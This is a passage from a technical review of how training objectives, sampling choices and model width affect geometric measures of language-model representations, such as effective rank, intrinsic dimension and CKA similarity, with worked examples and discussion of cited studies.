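| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks barely differ, even though the largest model has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. A peak of 19.2 means that the second neighbour is typically 5.3% further away than the first, and a peak of 22.1 means 4.6%. The MLE peaks vary more, by 29% from lowest to highest, and the two estimators rank the models slightly differently. All six models were trained to predict the next token, so these differences come from data, tokenisation, size and other training choices. A gap of two or three dimensions between models with different objectives would therefore be weak evidence that the objective mattered.

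It is also unclear whether these numbers measure dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that the layers of most networks are Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances only by a bounded factor and so can't increase the dimension of a set. Yet estimates rise through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The set of a language model's possible representations also has dimension zero, because the possible inputs are finite sequences of tokens, which makes the set countable.

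According to Schulte and Rügamer, the estimated dimension rises in early layers because a point's near and far neighbours move away from it by similar amounts, which brings the ratios of their distances closer to 1. The estimate changes across layers in much the same way as spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank. The estimators also fall further below the true dimension as it increases, which may help to explain why models of such different widths get similar estimates.

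Their theorem applies to infinitely small neighbourhoods, so an estimate may still describe the shape of the data at the scale of the neighbours used to compute it. If so, researchers need to report that scale. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports its estimates at six neighbourhood sizes, from 16 to 512.

### The same predictions with a different geometry

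Two models can make identical predictions and still differ on every measure described so far. Let h be the final representation after normalisation and W the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

A second model with final representation Ah and unembedding matrix WA⁻¹ therefore gives every token the same score as the first.

For example, let two contexts have representations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and let the unembedding rows for "are" and "is" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 3 and 1 in the first context, and 1 and 3 in the second. The cosine between the two representations is 0.6. Now multiply the first coordinate of each representation by 10 and divide the first coordinate of each unembedding row by 10. The scores don't change, but the cosine between the new representations, (30, 1) and (10, 3), is 0.97.

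If the representations vary at least slightly in all 768 directions, A can be chosen to give every direction equal variance, which raises the effective rank of the centred data to 768. Another choice of A stretches one direction until the effective rank is close to 1. The same predictions are therefore compatible with almost any effective rank in the final layer.

There are two restrictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed its input tokens and to score its output tokens, so the rewritten model would need a separate output matrix. In earlier layers, normalisation divides by a vector's size, which a general A would scale by different factors for different tokens. Rotations preserve length, so they are much easier to undo there.

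| Measure | Rotation | Scaling all vectors equally | Moving the mean | General invertible A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, participation ratio and decay exponent, on centred data | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Average cosine | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Partition-function isotropy | Can change | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

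Applying an invertible matrix A doesn't change the true dimension of a smooth surface, but it can change an estimate from a sample, because it can change which points are neighbours. It doesn't change what an unpenalised linear probe can predict, since the probe's weights can absorb A⁻¹ just as the unembedding matrix does.

Training still makes some versions of the geometry more likely than others. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 next-token models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, but the effective rank of the final representations varied much less. The researchers advise against treating the two ranks as interchangeable. The equation gives another reason not to, because A can make the representations more even while making the unembedding matrix less even.

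### How the choice of tokens changes the result

Small samples make representations look simpler than they are. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons sampled. Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model, so only P matters here. With 100 inputs, models with true values of 100 and 300 score about 50 and 75. With 2,000 inputs, they score about 95 and 261. Using the same number of inputs for both models therefore tends to preserve their order but not the size of the gap. The rule assumes that the vectors have similar lengths, and outlier tokens violate that assumption. Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator that leaves out the terms pairing an input with itself. On Llama 3, its estimate stayed nearly constant as they reduced the number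 of sentences, while the ordinary estimate fell.

Token frequency affects the scores because common tokens contribute more rows to the matrix. Suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of equal length. If the words are equally common, the uncentred data have an effective rank of 4, using squared singular values. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6, although the four vectors are the same. Two models with different tokenisers can get different scores on the same text solely because their token frequencies differ. Frequency may also affect the geometry during training. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, common tokens dominate the updates and push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions.

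The first position in a passage should be analyzed separately. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.623 between tokens elsewhere. In many larger models, the first token's vector also becomes very large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces this to one layer, where the vector suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input.

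Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a token whose vector is much longer than the others must dominate the spectrum, because the largest squared singular value of the matrix of token vectors is at least the squared length of its longest row. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 1, one direction accounts for more than 99.9% of the total squared length. In LLaMA3 8B, spectral entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when they removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token. Researchers comparing two training objectives can calculate the scores with and without the first token to see how much of the difference between the models comes from this effect.

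The choice of tokens can even reverse the pattern across layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy falls in the middle layers of several models, including Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy in Pythia-6.9B rises strongly in the early layers and falls in later ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used all the tokens of one prompt at a time, including the first, while Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token from each of 10,000 prompts. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

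Comparing models at the same layer number can also mislead. The first token's vector grows at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. Layer 5 of another model may come before that growth. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalisation changes it so drastically. The same step may explain part of the jump in cosine that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer.

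## Does a change in geometry show that a training objective improved the representations?

A researcher who finds that a new objective changed the effective rank still has to show that the change was an improvement. Teoh and colleagues make the most detailed case that a lower rank is better. They measured the rank of next-latent models and also ran several tests of the models' behaviour.

### Next-latent prediction on Manhattan taxi routes

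An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarise the past in one vector. Teoh and colleagues want each final-layer representation hₜ to be a belief state, a summary that predicts the rest of the sequence as well as the full history does:

P(future tokens | hₜ) = P(future tokens | x₁, …, xₜ)

They prove that this holds if, after training, the representation hₜ gives exactly the correct probabilities for the next token, and hₜ and that token together exactly determine hₜ₊₁. One could then predict a token from hₜ, use both to compute hₜ₊₁, and repeat until the end of the sequence. Next-latent prediction trains the model towards the second condition.

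The proof doesn't imply a low rank, because a belief state must contain enough information about the past but can also contain any amount of extra information. Even a complete copy of the history satisfies the definition. Only an experiment can show whether next-latent training removes the extra information.

For that experiment, Teoh and colleagues used 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as a list of turns. They trained models with 88 million parameters, 48 layers and a width of 384 on four objectives. One was joint multi-token prediction, in which the model receives the true intermediate tokens when it predicts a later one. Three of the four objectives extend beyond the next token, each by eight further steps.

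In the table below, sequence compression is the share of cases in which a model gives the same continuation after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. Detour robustness is the share of routes that stay legal when the experimenters replace the model's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time.

| Objective | Legal next turns | Valid routes | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Detour robustness |
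|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| Next-latent | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

The next-latent model has the lowest rank and is best or joint best on every other measure. Teoh and colleagues conclude that it learned a better and more compact model of the city. The other models' results fit this conclusion less well. Multi-token prediction cut the rank by almost two-thirds compared with next-token prediction, but sequence compression stayed about the same. Joint multi-token prediction produced the highest rank and by far the worst sequence compression, yet its routes were slightly more robust to detours than those of the next-token model. Teoh and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

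The ranks also come from different parts of the models. Those for the next-token and next-latent models come from the final layer, the multi-token model's comes from the output of its next-token head, and the joint model's comes from the vectors that enter its extra module. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two final-layer ranks, 160.1 and 52.7.

Even there, nobody knows what the rank should be. Teoh and colleagues argue that a city with 4,580 intersections should need only a modest number of dimensions. Two coordinates can locate an intersection on a map, but a model could also use hundreds of directions to distinguish intersections. It must also represent the destination, and there are about 21 million combinations of location and destination. The route tests are stronger evidence of a good internal map because the street plan determines the right answers.

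### What the next-latent representations can predict

Teoh and colleagues also trained eight-layer models with GPT-2 Small's width of 768 on 2.7 million short children's stories. They then froze each model and fitted 20 linear probes to its representations, one for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. They compared each probe's loss with that of the matching probe on a next-token model.

Probes on the multi-token and joint multi-token models were worse at predicting the next token than probes on the next-token model, and their performance declined sharply at longer distances. Probes on the next-latent models matched those on the next-token model for the next token and gave the best predictions at the longest distances, whether the models were trained to predict one or eight steps ahead.

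These probes test something close to the training target. hₜ can help predict hₜ₊₁ only if it carries information about tokens beyond the next one. Because the same loss applies to hₜ₊₁, training also encourages hₜ to carry information about tokens further ahead than the number of steps used in training. The probe results are good evidence that the objective did what its designers intended. They don't show whether grammatical number or any other property became easier to read from the representations, or whether a person would understand the representations better.

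Still, resemblance to the training target can't fully explain the lead, because probes did worse on the multi-token prediction model, whose objective is even closer to the probing task. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict later tokens directly from the same shared representation that the probes used.

Other tests measured what the models could do. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Teoh and colleagues used models with the same depth, width and number of heads as GPT-2 Small. Averaged over three seeds, next-token prediction solved 33.1% of the puzzles and next-latent prediction, looking one step ahead, solved 54.8%. Training only on the distance between predicted and real representations gave 50.7%, while training only on the match between their token probabilities gave 38.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the loss that acts on the representations. When next-latent and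 multi-token prediction both looked eight steps ahead, next-latent prediction's advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points (58.7% against 57.3%).

In a second planning task, the model had to find the one branch of a graph that led to a target. Next-latent models solved nearly all of these problems on three graph shapes, with five seeds per shape.

A third task, in which two-layer transformers learned to track rearrangements of five objects over 12 steps, gives more direct evidence about the representations. Teoh and colleagues ran the small network that predicts the next representation on its own, with the transformer supplying only the starting vector. The network stayed more than 95% accurate over 36 steps, although the transformer failed at that length. It had evidently learned a reusable rule for updating the representation, which a low rank could not have shown.

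The benefits were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Average accuracy on multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks was 58.82% with next-token prediction, 58.79% with next-latent prediction one step ahead, and 59.21% with next-latent prediction two steps ahead. Perplexity, a measure of next-token error, rose from 10.52 with next-token prediction to 10.83 and 10.88 with one-step and two-step next-latent prediction. They report no effective ranks for these models and acknowledge that they did not study the structure of the representations, so their results don't show whether the reduction in rank on taxi routes also occurs in a model of English.

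### Low rank as collapse

In joint-embedding prediction, a low rank can mean that the representations have lost almost all their information. Dinh and Vo attribute the problem to the squared-error loss. Suppose "coffee" and "tea" are equally likely to fill the gap in "She poured the ___", and the target encoder represents them as +1 and −1. The best single prediction is 0, which represents neither word, and the average squared error is 1. If the encoders move the two words to +0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01. Training can reduce the loss by erasing the difference between the words' representations. A model that predicts tokens avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of 50%.

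Dinh and Vo tested pure joint-embedding prediction on 100,000 English sentences, using 24-layer encoders of width 1,024. On held-out sentences, the effective rank stayed at about 4.66 from around step 2,000 until step 9,340, when it rose suddenly. It then fell to 1.57, while the average cosine similarity between sentences approached 1.

In a separate comparison on 3 million sentences, the trained encoders were frozen and used for classification. The joint-embedding model scored 50.0% on a two-way test of film-review sentiment and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both at chance. A model trained on masked prediction scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

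Effective rank alone would have been a poor warning of the collapse. An image model that Dinh and Vo trained with the same method did not collapse, yet its rank settled between 4.7 and 4.85, barely above the text model's rank before the collapse. On training sentences, the collapsing text model's rank rose to about 500. Dinh and Vo attribute this rise to the model fitting noise in individual batches, although dropout or other differences in how the software processes training and held-out text could contribute. They computed rank from covariance eigenvalues, so these numbers can't be compared with the taxi results.

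They also suggest that the context stopped being informative about the missing words before the collapse. Five more runs ended in collapse, but they offer less support for that order because their representations had little variety to lose. The rank was close to its minimum for the first five passes through the data, and cosine similarity stayed near 1 for almost all of training.

A joint-embedding loss can improve accuracy when it is combined with a token-prediction loss. Dinh and Vo cite results for LLM-JEPA on turning English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Accuracy was 0% with the joint-embedding loss alone, 57.29% with the token loss alone and 70.42% with both. A related method, DLLM-JEPA, adds a joint-embedding loss to masked diffusion. With four worked examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA on mathematical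 word problems from 42.6% to 61.3%. The effective rank and cosine similarity of the model's pooled representations stayed close to their original values, so a large gain in ability can evidently occur with almost no change in these measures.

In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) treats a higher rank as better. Boukhari trained two encoders of width 512 on Wikipedia, one with masked prediction and the other with a mixture of masked and joint-embedding prediction. Measuring the rank of sentence representations requires pooling, which combines each sentence's token vectors into one. The table shows that the pooling method determines which model has the higher effective rank on a set of film reviews.

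| Pooling method | Mixed objective | Masked prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value in each coordinate | 384 | 364 |
| Average | 242 | 249 |
| Attention-weighted average | 231 | 255 |

Boukhari emphasises the first row and reports that the mixed objective gives a higher rank on all five datasets with that method. However, the detailed results show that the mixed model has a slightly lower rank on one set of paraphrases, 299 against 301. With average pooling, the mixed model has the lower rank on all five. Boukhari also used average pooling to test accuracy, and the models were close. On film-review sentiment, the mixed model scored 67.6% and the masked one 68.7%.

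For every dataset and pooling method, the mixed model's vectors spread more evenly over the sphere than the masked model's after all were rescaled to the same length. Probes also recovered less information about individual words from the mixed model. On the film reviews, with attention-weighted pooling, they identified the sentence's most frequent word 66.3% of the time, against 75.4% for the masked model. The probe results are more informative about what the objective changed than either rank is, but with only one model of each kind, the difference could come from variation between training runs.

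Useless representations can also have a high rank. Dinh and Vo describe a target made of random noise, with equal variance in every direction, plus a tiny signal from the context. Its effective rank is as high as possible, but it contains almost no information about the text. They conclude that avoiding collapse is necessary but not sufficient.

### How batch size and weight decay move the rank

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying one setting at a time, and mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. All the models were trained with next-token prediction, so the objective can't explain any differences in their geometry.

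| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, from 32 to 512 sequences | Rises, mostly in small models | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay, from 0.01 to 0.5 | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; moderate increases help larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Falls in small models, rises in large ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
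| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

The best models usually had a high rank, but the settings in the table can raise both the rank and the loss. For the last row, Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and trained on more tokens by using larger batches, so some of the rise in rank probably comes from batch size.

Models with nearly the same loss could have very different ranks. Rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5. Many of the weak models with a high rank had trained on few tokens in large batches.

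A low rank doesn't necessarily worsen the loss later either. In Pythia-14M, the loss gets worse near the end of training, just as the rank drops sharply, and earlier researchers had blamed the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration, except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained the model on fewer tokens in small batches, its rank gradually fell to a low level, but the loss still didn't rise.

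Rank helped predict how well a model keeps its performance after quantisation, which stores its weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, performed well despite a very low rank but deteriorated badly after quantisation. Rank was much less useful for predicting how well models learned from further training on code.

Kulkarni and colleagues advise researchers to compare geometric measures only between models trained with matched settings, and to test the models on tasks as well. Matched settings may not be enough when the models have different objectives. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update. If so, a masked model that computes its loss on 15% of its tokens might behave as though it had smaller batches than a next-token model trained on the same text.

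These results don't explain the gap in the taxi experiment, because Teoh and colleagues list one batch size and one weight decay for that task. They also measured representations, whose rank is less sensitive to such settings than the rank of the unembedding matrix.

### Rank rises and falls as a model learns

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the final-layer representations of Pythia and OLMo-2 models through pretraining, using the last token of each passage of web text. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank dropped quickly during learning-rate warmup, then doubled or tripled, and then fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The larger OLMo-2 model's effective rank may have started growing again later in training.

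Abilities improved while the rank was rising and while it was falling. During the expansion, the probabilities that Pythia models assigned to answers grew closer to those of a simple method that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training text. The similarity peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved throughout both phases, but most of the improvement on open trivia questions came during the contraction. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe these links between rank and ability as correlations.

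The phases complicate comparing two objectives at the same training step. In this invented example, both models follow the same path, but model B learns half as fast.

| Training step | Rank of model A | Rank of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 150 | 200 |
| 80,000 | 120 | 150 |

B's objective seems to halve the rank at step 20,000 and raise it by a third at step 40,000. Plotting rank against step for both models would show that they follow the same path, which a single checkpoint can't reveal.

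The objective may also change how the geometry develops during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained to predict classes. The contraction appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes, and both conditions hold for language models. When they replaced the usual token-prediction loss with squared error, the rank rose and levelled off without contracting. It is therefore plausible that the geometry develops differently in models trained to predict representations, but a small linear model is weak evidence about a transformer trained with both kinds of loss.

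In later training, the same change in rank can accompany a gain on one measure and a loss on another. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the rank in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting model was more reliable but less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it was more likely than its predecessor to find a correct answer within 16 attempts, but less likely to do so within 256.

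### What changes with the width of the model

Rank describes how many directions a model uses, but not whether those directions matter for its predictions. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* introduces a metric for this, Subspace PGA. It tests whether the distances between a layer's representations align more closely with the subspace that the unembedding matrix reads than with random subspaces of the same size. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the alignment exceeds the mean for random subspaces.

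For example, suppose three contexts have the representations (0, 0), (1, 100) and (10, 0), and the unembedding matrix uses only the first number. The model then makes similar predictions in the first two contexts and different ones in the third. But the first representation is about 100 away from the second and only 10 away from the third. Removing the second number changes these distances to 1 and 10, which match how similar the predictions are.

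Xu applied the metric to seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The peak scores were between 9 and 24, far above chance. But in the late layers of models with a width of 1,024 or less, the alignment gradually disappeared during training, even as the loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu found that a few dominant directions in the narrow models had moved away from the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the structure was still there. Neither the loss nor the spectral measures revealed the difference between narrow and wide models.

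GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, is one of the narrow models. It may not behave exactly like the others, because it uses one matrix for both input and output tokens while Pythia uses two. If it does behave like them, comparisons of its late layers could depend mostly on how each objective affects a few dominant directions. An objective that keeps those directions from dominating would appear to organise the representations better. That apparent advantage could disappear at a width of 2,048, where ordinary next-token training also preserves the alignment.

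Some geometric patterns seem to hold across model sizes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found their three phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the smallest of which has the same width as GPT-2 Small. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effect of batch size weakened as models grew. They suggest that this is because halving the rank means losing 32 directions at a width of 64 but 384 at a width of 768.

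The taxi models have roughly as many parameters as GPT-2 Small has outside its embeddings, but they are half as wide and four times as deep, so doubling their ranks would not predict the ranks in GPT-2 Small. A researcher who finds a geometric difference at width 768 can check whether it remains after removing the few largest directions, then train models with the same two objectives at a width of at least 2,048.

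## Can similarity scores show whether two objectives produced different representations?

Effective rank describes one model at a time, and two models with the same rank can represent the same inputs in completely different ways. Similarity scores compare two models' representations of the same text. The most widely used score is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which ranges from 0 to 1.

### Why neurons can't be matched by number

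Neuron 5 in one model need not correspond to neuron 5 in the other. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons, and reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the MLP's output identical. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) describes this symmetry and a similar one for attention heads. The residual stream allows even more such changes because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one can rotate it.

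Matching individual neurons across models mostly fails too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. Because these models differed only in their seed, a poor match between neurons is no evidence that two objectives produced different representations.

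One solution is to align the models first. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this with one rotation for the whole residual stream and a separate reordering of each MLP's neurons. CKA needs no alignment because it compares how each model relates the inputs to one another, not individual neurons.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

To calculate linear CKA, a researcher runs n inputs through both models and stacks the representations from one layer of each into matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first model, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second. Both tables are n × n even if the models have different widths, and rotating a model's representations doesn't change its table. CKA measures how well the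 tables agree:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Procrustes distance instead rotates one model's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures what is left over. If both matrices are centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1, the squared distance is

d² = min over rotations R of ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k closest inputs that the two models have in common.

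In a toy example, model A represents "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" with one number, which is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Model B stores the same number and a second one, which is +s for words starting with "c" and −s for the others.

| Size of B's second number (s) | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance, from 0 to 2 | Words with the same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 4 of 4 |
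| 3 | 0.11 | 1.37 | 0 of 4 |

A linear probe could separate animals from vehicles perfectly in every case. The scores differ because they depend on how large the spelling information is compared with the shared information. CKA is especially sensitive to this because it gives extra weight to directions with high variance. In GPT-2's last layer, where one to three coordinates dominate cosine similarity even after centring, a CKA score may mostly reflect those coordinates.

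The three measures also ignore different changes to a model:

| Change to one model's representations | CKA | Procrustes distance | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating them or reordering the coordinates | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying them all by one number | Same | Same if scaled first | Same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Changes | Changes | Can change |
| Changing distances but keeping their order | Changes | Changes | Same |

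### How random data can score near 1

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA score of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions.

This happens because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Each input has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other input, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises the CKA score. For random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, the score is roughly d / (d + n), which gives 0.976 here. With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and 500 inputs, it would be about 0.61. Real representations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower.

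The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero, which leaves only comparisons between different inputs. If K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred tables after this change and **1** is a column of ones, it computes

H(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3))

The second and third terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)), and it reduced Tang and colleagues' score from 0.976 to 0.001. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this estimator is too low when only a sample of neurons is available, which is a problem for brain recordings but not for language models.

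Even after debiasing, two models can score well above zero without being unusually alike. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 200 questions. None was derived from another, yet every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, presumably because questions that share words get similar vectors even in an untrained network.

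### The dispute over calibration

These biases matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the evidence comes from two artefacts. Wider models score higher by chance, as in the random example. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, so some will score well by luck.

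Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the representation of one sentence is paired with that of another, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of chance scores. If τ is roughly its 95th percentile and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle is applied to all the layers and the best pair is taken again, so the threshold also includes the increase that comes from picking the best pair by chance.

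Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes similarity from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is k / (n − 1), about 1% here, whatever the model's width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

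In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove or reverse a trend. They show that the average CKA after shuffling is

√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of each model's representations. The threshold for a best-of-many score tends to follow the layers with the highest participation ratio, which may not be the layers that produced the best score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.60 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the order has reversed.

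Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, again comparing them with vision models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

Calibration changed the trends for debiased CKA and neighbour overlap by at most 0.06. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results involve only three model sizes each, and a preregistered prediction that Pythia would also lose its trend was wrong. Still, the reply gives good reason to doubt that calibrated CKA has ruled out convergence in overall geometry.

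Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The number of inputs also affects the overlap. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, because each input's ten nearest neighbours were then much closer to it.

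GPT-2-scale models trained with different objectives usually have the same width and depth, but the chance levels of their similarity scores can still differ. Next-latent prediction cut the effective rank of the taxi models by two-thirds, and a change like that would probably lower the chance level of plain CKA. Debiased CKA avoids this problem, and choosing the layers in advance avoids the dispute over best-of-many scores.

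In *Centered Kernel Distance* (November 2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analysed an alternative to CKA that measures the difference between the two tables of inner products instead of their agreement. They prove that the square of this distance can be estimated without bias, which is impossible for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. They tested it on image networks and recordings from monkeys, not on language models. The distance is also sensitive to activation scale, so two models that differ only in the size of their activations would look different. Scaling both tables to the same size removes that problem but turns the squared distance into 2 − 2 × CKA, which cannot be estimated without bias.

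### Seeds as a yardstick

Unrelated models can score 0.7, and identically trained models can score well below 1, so a similarity score for two objectives means little without a comparison of several seeds of the same objective. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) made this comparison for next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same data, architecture and starting weights. It used PWCCA, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose activations are strongly correlated, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. Changing the objective reduced similarity much more than changing the seed did.

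The masked and translation models were more similar to each other than to the next-token model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is partly because both attend to the whole sentence, so some of the difference may come from the attention mask. To find out what had changed, they needed another method, and estimated how much information each layer contains about the current word. They found that next-token models steadily lose this information, while masked models lose some of it and then recover it in the top two layers.

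Touchent and de la Clergerie used the difference between seeds as a baseline to find which layers an objective affects. They compared their encoder that had temporarily switched to next-token prediction with one that had used masked prediction throughout, and divided 1 − CKA for this pair by 1 − CKA for two masked models with different seeds. Averaged over layers, the differences were similar, at 56.5% for the change of objective and 49.7% for the change of seed. But in layers 0 to 7, changing the objective made 5 to 44 times as much difference as changing the seed. In the later layers, the ratio was close to 1.

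An intervention supported this result. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase lowered the average score on eight medical tasks from 61.6% to 59.3%, close to the 58.9% of the model trained only on masked prediction. Freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%. The CKA values are less certain, because the study used the plain version of CKA with 500 texts and 768 dimensions. The seed comparison is also narrow, since both masked models started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same data in the same order.

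Even so, their CKA was only about 0.50. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the strong claim that models with the same architecture but different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. That is hard to reconcile with this result, because CKA would be 1 if the representations differed only by a rotation.

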